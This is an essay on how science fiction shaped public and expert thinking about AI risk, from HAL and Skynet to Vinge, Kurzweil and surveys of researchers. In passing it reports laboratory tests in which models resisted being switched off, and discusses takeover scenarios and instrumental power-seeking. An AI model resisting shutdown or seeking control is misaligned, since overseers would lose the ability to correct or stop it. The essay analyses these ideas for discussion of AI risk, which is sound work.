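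Two groups that disagree about almost everything else both complain that films misdirect public concern about AI. Those who worry about present harms say that armed robots distract from biased software, which has no physical form to show. Those who fear a catastrophe object, as Yudkowsky did, that films teach people to worry about the wrong things. The second group also risks ridicule, since journalists, as Goode observes, use Skynet both to dramatise a danger and to mock anyone who takes it seriously. Some people will dismiss the idea of a machine resisting being switched off simply because it sounds like a film plot, even after laboratory tests in which models did resist.

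Luke Goode, who teaches media studies at the University of Auckland, accepts that popular coverage often misleads but doubts that better facts would be enough. AI, and especially its future, is hard to understand, and most people will not discuss it unless something catches their imagination. He argues that "evocative stories" can draw people into the debate, and that critics should look for what makes existing stories compelling before trying to replace them.

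The Budapest interviews give Goode some support, since films gave students with no technical training something to say about control and dependence. The message tests support him less, because the most dramatic story moved people to act least. Goode also sees a danger in stories that present the future as already settled. In his view, Kurzweil's singularity works as a myth about the fate of humanity that leaves out which humans will benefit and who will own the machines. Many British respondents in 2019 already felt they had no say. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?", and about 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

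Friendly fictional machines may mislead people too. The anthropologist Beth Singler points out in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that a fictional AI has to talk because other characters need to deal with it, and that this strengthens people's habit of treating conversation as a sign of intelligence. The article warns that users may then trust a chatbot's answers without checking them. An experiment by Markus Appel and co-authors gives this worry some support. People who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea afterwards of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. The clearer their idea, the more closely they connected the robots with themselves.

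## What the stories did to expert expectations

AI researchers decide what to build and which dangers to study, so if stories have shaped their expectations, the effect could matter more than a shift in public mood. The direct evidence is limited to one small set of interviews, some counts of how often research papers mention fictional robots, and the recollections of a few influential people.

### What researchers read

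For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a role in six areas:

- choosing what to research
- choosing the career in the first place
- forming a community with other researchers
- explaining the work to colleagues, students and the public
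- thinking about ethics
- imagining the societies that the work might lead to

One researcher had wanted to become a real-life Susan Calvin, the robot expert in Asimov's stories. Another, who worked on network technology, recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* gave his team no research ideas but made them think about a cooler interface. A researcher who studied computers and emotion credited the crime writer Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of people. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) similarly uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, to argue that literature influenced his work.

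Engineers very rarely build something because a novelist invented it, according to *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022). People often cite Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellite as an example of this happening, but he proposed it in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, not in a story. Marvin Minsky did spend six months trying to realise an idea from Clarke's fiction, the space elevator, but without success.

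Fiction more often worked as a shared language. At one major British AI centre, two communal areas are named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Interviewees also had to know *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* to talk to the public, if only to explain why their own work was nothing like them.

Twenty interviews can reveal the kinds of influence stories had on researchers, but not how common each kind was. If one researcher in ten had entered the field because of a novel, twenty interviews would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. But if five of the twenty gave that reason, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent, even if the researchers were a random sample. People who agree to talk about their reading may also read more than their colleagues.

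*On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction* (2024) cites a study in which 93 per cent of British astronomers were interested in science fiction and 69 per cent thought it had influenced their career or life. Respondents answered by putting stickers on a poster, so those who dislike the genre may not have taken part. Even a reliable figure for AI researchers would not show what they expected from AI, since an admirer of *2001* might remember HAL as a murderer or as an impressive machine.

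### Robots in research papers

In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched a large digital library of computing research for 18 famous fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017. Of these mentions, 60 were utopian, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. WALL-E, the lovable robot of the 2008 film, came up 20 times, HAL 15 times, and the Terminator, the tabloids' favourite, twice.

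Mentions of HAL counted as both dystopian and utopian. One paper used HAL as a warning about designers who had failed to rank a machine's goals properly, which is close to Clarke's own explanation. Another complained that a real chatbot was less intelligent than HAL, so that mention counted as utopian.

For *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) randomly sampled 500 of the 1,647 papers in an engineering library that contained the words "science fiction". About three quarters used the phrase only once. *Star Trek* appeared in 28 papers, *2001* in 23 and *The Terminator* in 13, and HAL was the most frequently mentioned character.

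By Jordan's count, 66 per cent of the papers used science fiction for inspiration or innovation. Without the 70 papers in a category called "Unreal SF", the share is 52 per cent. Two people tested the categories on a smaller sample and agreed just well enough to support tentative conclusions.

Computing researchers mostly mention fiction when they want to describe something worth building. This is poor evidence about what they fear, because an engineer who worries about HAL has little reason to say so in a paper on speech recognition and is more likely to mention a likeable robot in the introduction. Both samples also end in 2017, and neither library was the main venue for the early debate on AI risk, much of which took place on websites and at small conferences.

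### HAL as a yardstick

HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997 in Clarke's novel, and researchers marked the date with the collection *HAL's Legacy*. In it, Daniel Dennett asked an unusual question: whether HAL had committed murder. By contrast, the book's editor, Stork, proposed to compare the "predictions" about computers in *2001* with the facts, in the summary of a talk he gave at Stanford that month. He called it the most scientifically precise feature film ever made.

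Most of the sixteen chapters that Stork collected are about an ability or a component, such as chess, vision, common sense or reliable hardware. Some technical chapters take their titles from HAL's most chilling lines, such as "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that" for one on how HAL could use language and "That's something I could not allow to happen" for one on planning. Kurzweil wrote about speech recognition, and Minsky gave an interview about his time on the set. Only the last chapter, by Dennett, is about who is to blame when HAL kills.

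A journalist reviewing the state of the art for *Wired*, Garfinkel (1997), in *2001 Double Take*, described much of the book as a guessing game about how close the film had come to getting the technology right. He then went through HAL's abilities himself:

| HAL's ability | Garfinkel's verdict in January 1997 |
|---|---|
| Recognising continuous speech | Close, and likely by 2001 |
| Reading lips | Perhaps the gist of a conversation within ten years |
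| Speaking naturally | About five years away |
| Seeing | Separate systems could do each task, but no one system could do them all |
| Understanding language, common sense | Nobody knew how |

In *2001*, HAL reads lips to discover the plan to disconnect it. Clarke, one of HAL's two creators, thought computers would never be able to do this and did not want the scene in the film, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect.

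Stork told a local reporter, Wurth, in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, that the main lesson of *HAL's Legacy* was that the film-makers had been optimistic. He meant that they had expected too much of computers by 2001, not that they had thought too well of HAL's character. Yee (1997), in a review of the book, blamed the discipline more than the film-makers, because researchers' own forecasts had failed in the same way. HAL was partly the researchers' idea, since Kubrick had asked Minsky what computers would be able to do. Experts who later found HAL plausible were therefore to some extent agreeing with expectations their own teachers had held.

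The physicist Stephen Wolfram told Stork that *2001* had been his favourite film as a child, because of "all the technology". He thought nobody had built a HAL because the key ideas were missing, not because computers were too slow. He expected thinking machines in perhaps ten to twenty-five years. The upper end of that range, 2021, was a good guess. His explanation for the lack of a HAL looks weaker, since language models needed vast computing power as well as new ideas.

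In 1997, it was reasonable to treat HAL as a list of engineering problems. AT&T had spent more than forty years learning to make a machine recognise six spoken words, and nobody could have put such a machine in control of a ship's air supply. But the habit continued after the conditions that justified it had changed. In 2020, Stork still put "sci fi" in quotation marks when he mentioned the danger of AI running amok.

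### Readers who changed the field

A few people have described how a book changed what they did with their lives. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments against human-like machine villains appeared a few years later, recalled taking Vernor Vinge's *True Names* out of a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which the world would pass out of human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

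The sentence on page 47 comes from a note in which Vinge discusses one of his own stories, and he makes the same claim in his 1993 lecture. Yudkowsky found the sentence while reading science fiction, but he was responding to an argument, not a plot. At first he wanted to bring the singularity about sooner. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and within a few years he was working mainly on the danger.

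Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* gives Vinge too much credit when it claims that his essays contain basically all the concepts people in AI still argue about. Wiener had described the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose in 1960, and Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Vinge openly built on Good's work.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, credited Kurzweil's non-fiction book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with forming his expectations. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had read it around 2001 and come to believe two of its points, that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He concluded that methods able to use both would become very valuable. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level artificial general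 intelligence (AGI) unchanged, with an average date of 2028.

Legg has been unusually consistent about that date. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He took from Kurzweil a trend that anyone could check, but did not adopt the nanobots, the merger or Kurzweil's optimism. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered diseases.

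Kurzweil's circle also helped DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky's institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. Hassabis has recalled that he went hoping to meet Thiel and talked to him about chess. Thiel became one of the company's first investors. Most laboratories that openly aimed to build general intelligence would have had difficulty persuading ordinary investors in 2010, so it probably helped to have a conference of people who already took the idea seriously.

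Banks's Culture novels have influential admirers too, including Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. He named SpaceX's landing ships after starships in the novels, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. The novels seem to have given him a picture of AI going well, but the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* seem to have given him reasons to fear that it could go badly. In 2014 he recommended the book and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

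Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ended his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture defeats a cruel empire at the elaborate game on which its society rests. Amodei took the novel to suggest that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run. But Banks chose the outcome, so the novel can't be evidence for that claim. Banks also gave the Culture overwhelming technical superiority, and his hero takes part only because a machine blackmails him.

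Earlier in the same essay, Amodei advised people to avoid a science-fiction tone when discussing AI because it makes listeners take the claims less seriously. He still finds fiction useful for openings and endings. His January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with a scene from the film version of Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

These recollections show that the books reached people who later became influential in AI, but not that AI would have developed differently without them. Thousands of others read Vinge, Kurzweil or Banks and went into other work, but interviewers don't ask them about it. People who read the same books also went in different directions. Yudkowsky came to campaign against building superintelligence, while Legg, Musk and Amodei founded companies that are trying to build very powerful AI.

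### "That's just science fiction"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits 2026 better, because several companies are now openly trying to build machines smarter than people.

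Ng also picked a poor target when he rejected the film plot of an "evil" machine. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom had already rejected it, arguing that a machine could be dangerous without hating anybody.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, made a more detailed case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's hopes of space colonies and immortality, and its fear of a hostile superintelligence, owe a great deal to old science fiction and do not hold up scientifically. The scientific objections matter more than where the ideas came from. If radiation and poisonous soil would make a Martian colony fail, it would fail whoever first imagined it. Whether an argument about AI is sound likewise doesn't depend on whether it began in fiction.

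The artist and scholar Grba (2025) discusses similar topics more harshly in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He calls speculation about advanced AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless", and suspects that large AI companies talk about extinction partly to win rules that favour them. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, such speculations would "remain in the realm of science fiction" and could not guide policy.

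Some of this criticism is misdirected. Grba objects that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom agrees, since he argues that a machine would seek power as a means to whatever other goal it had. Grba also treats superintelligence as an unsupported assumption. That was easier to do before AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though surpassing people in nearly every field would still be a further step.

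A better point in the same paper is that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check forecasts about it against similar cases. This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but it doesn't justify calm, because people who expect a safe outcome have no similar cases to rely on either.

The usual reply to this line of attack is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. In a strong example from physics, Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel about atomic bombs, in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Anyone who dismissed his worry about a bomb because he had met the idea in science fiction would have been wrong. But the evidence that a bomb would work came from experiments with uranium, not from the novel, and most technologies in Wells's fiction, such as the time machine, have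 not been made to work.

The origin of a belief matters more when someone offers the belief as evidence. If researchers would fear AI because of *2001* whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear is weak evidence of danger. The same applies to researchers who laugh at the risk because it reminds them of *The Terminator*.

### The futures nobody wrote

Critics make a stronger case when they argue that reading the same fiction narrows the range of futures experts consider. Grba writes that science fiction can make certain concepts canonical regardless of their validity, at the expense of alternatives. This objection holds even if every argument about superintelligence is sound, because a sound argument about one danger can still draw attention away from another that no novel has described.

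The reading studies lend it some support. Dillon reports that the stories her interviewees shared may be mainly by white British and American men, and she warns that a canon that draws some people into the field may keep others out. Jordan found mentions of 72 science-fiction authors in his sample of papers, but fourteen of them accounted for about three quarters of the mentions, and Asimov led by a clear margin. Neither study shows that this narrow range of stories led anyone to overlook a danger.

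In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine whether stories about AI narrow the policy options considered. They compare a MIRI statement warning of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute focused on AI's present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of technology as more or less fixed, and so crowd out more flexible kinds of regulation. Andreessen's manifesto also associates cautious people with Frankenstein and the Terminator, which makes it easier to dismiss their objections as fiction without answering them.

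The paper's own readings don't fit its conclusion very well. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, which would be pointless if its path were fixed, and DAIR insists that communities can refuse harmful systems. Because the paper covers one text per camp, it can show how three organisations write, but not which options officials stopped considering.

Early writers on AI safety followed the films only in part. Their machines feel no hatred or pride, but a single machine, or a small number of them, still becomes far more capable than everyone else and takes control, much as Colossus does. Stories like that of Simmons's Core, which gains power slowly by being useful, are less familiar. So are stories about a team of ordinary AI agents in which each assumes that another has checked the work. If safety researchers were slower to study such cases, shared stories may be one reason.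 Another is that a single agent is much easier to describe mathematically.

### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys show how many researchers take the danger seriously but reveal little about their reasons. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. Of its 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy. Müller and Bostrom asked them to suppose that machines reach human-level intelligence and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. On average, the respondents gave an existential catastrophe an 18 per cent chance.

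That average combines groups that gave very different answers. The 72 respondents from conferences on general machine intelligence gave 24 per cent, while 29 of the most-cited researchers in AI gave 8 per cent. People who attend these conferences have usually already decided that such machines are worth discussing, and they are also the most likely to have read Vinge and Kurzweil. But the survey's questions about the respondents covered only their expertise and discipline, so it can't show whether reading those writers affected their answers.

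Katja Grace and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent.

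A different version of the question asked about the same outcome when it resulted from "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice that for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because every case in which loss of control causes extinction is also a case in which AI causes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Still, experts as a group rated the more specific disaster as more likely, as people tend to do when a cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and a great many films are about humans failing to control AI.

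Shared reading also affects how much weight a large survey deserves. If the errors in n people's estimates have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their answers is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 2,778 people and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten. For the earlier survey's 170 people it comes to between nine and ten, so sixteen times as many respondents would add almost nothing. Nobody knows the real correlation, and the same films are only one possible source of it, along with the same training and the same employers. Nor does the formula reveal whether the shared error makes experts too worried or not worried enough.

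Researchers who survey experts about their reasons tend to offer them arguments to judge. Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's account of the problem, in which a capable machine pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about. A little over half called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Russell's account is close to Wiener's bottle factory and doesn't involve a robot that rebels. But people who agree with an argument on a questionnaire may have first started to worry for a different reason.

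A smaller survey suggests that many experts have never heard the main arguments about AI risk. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Most of those who agreed must therefore have had another reason, which might have been a different argument, a film, the behaviour of current systems or the opinion of respected colleagues.

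The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence. Some may have dismissed the danger because they knew it only from films. It is just as possible that experts who were already worried read the literature, while the others saw no need to. Researchers could test these explanations by explaining instrumental convergence to a randomly chosen half of a group of AI experts, then comparing how likely each half thought the danger was.
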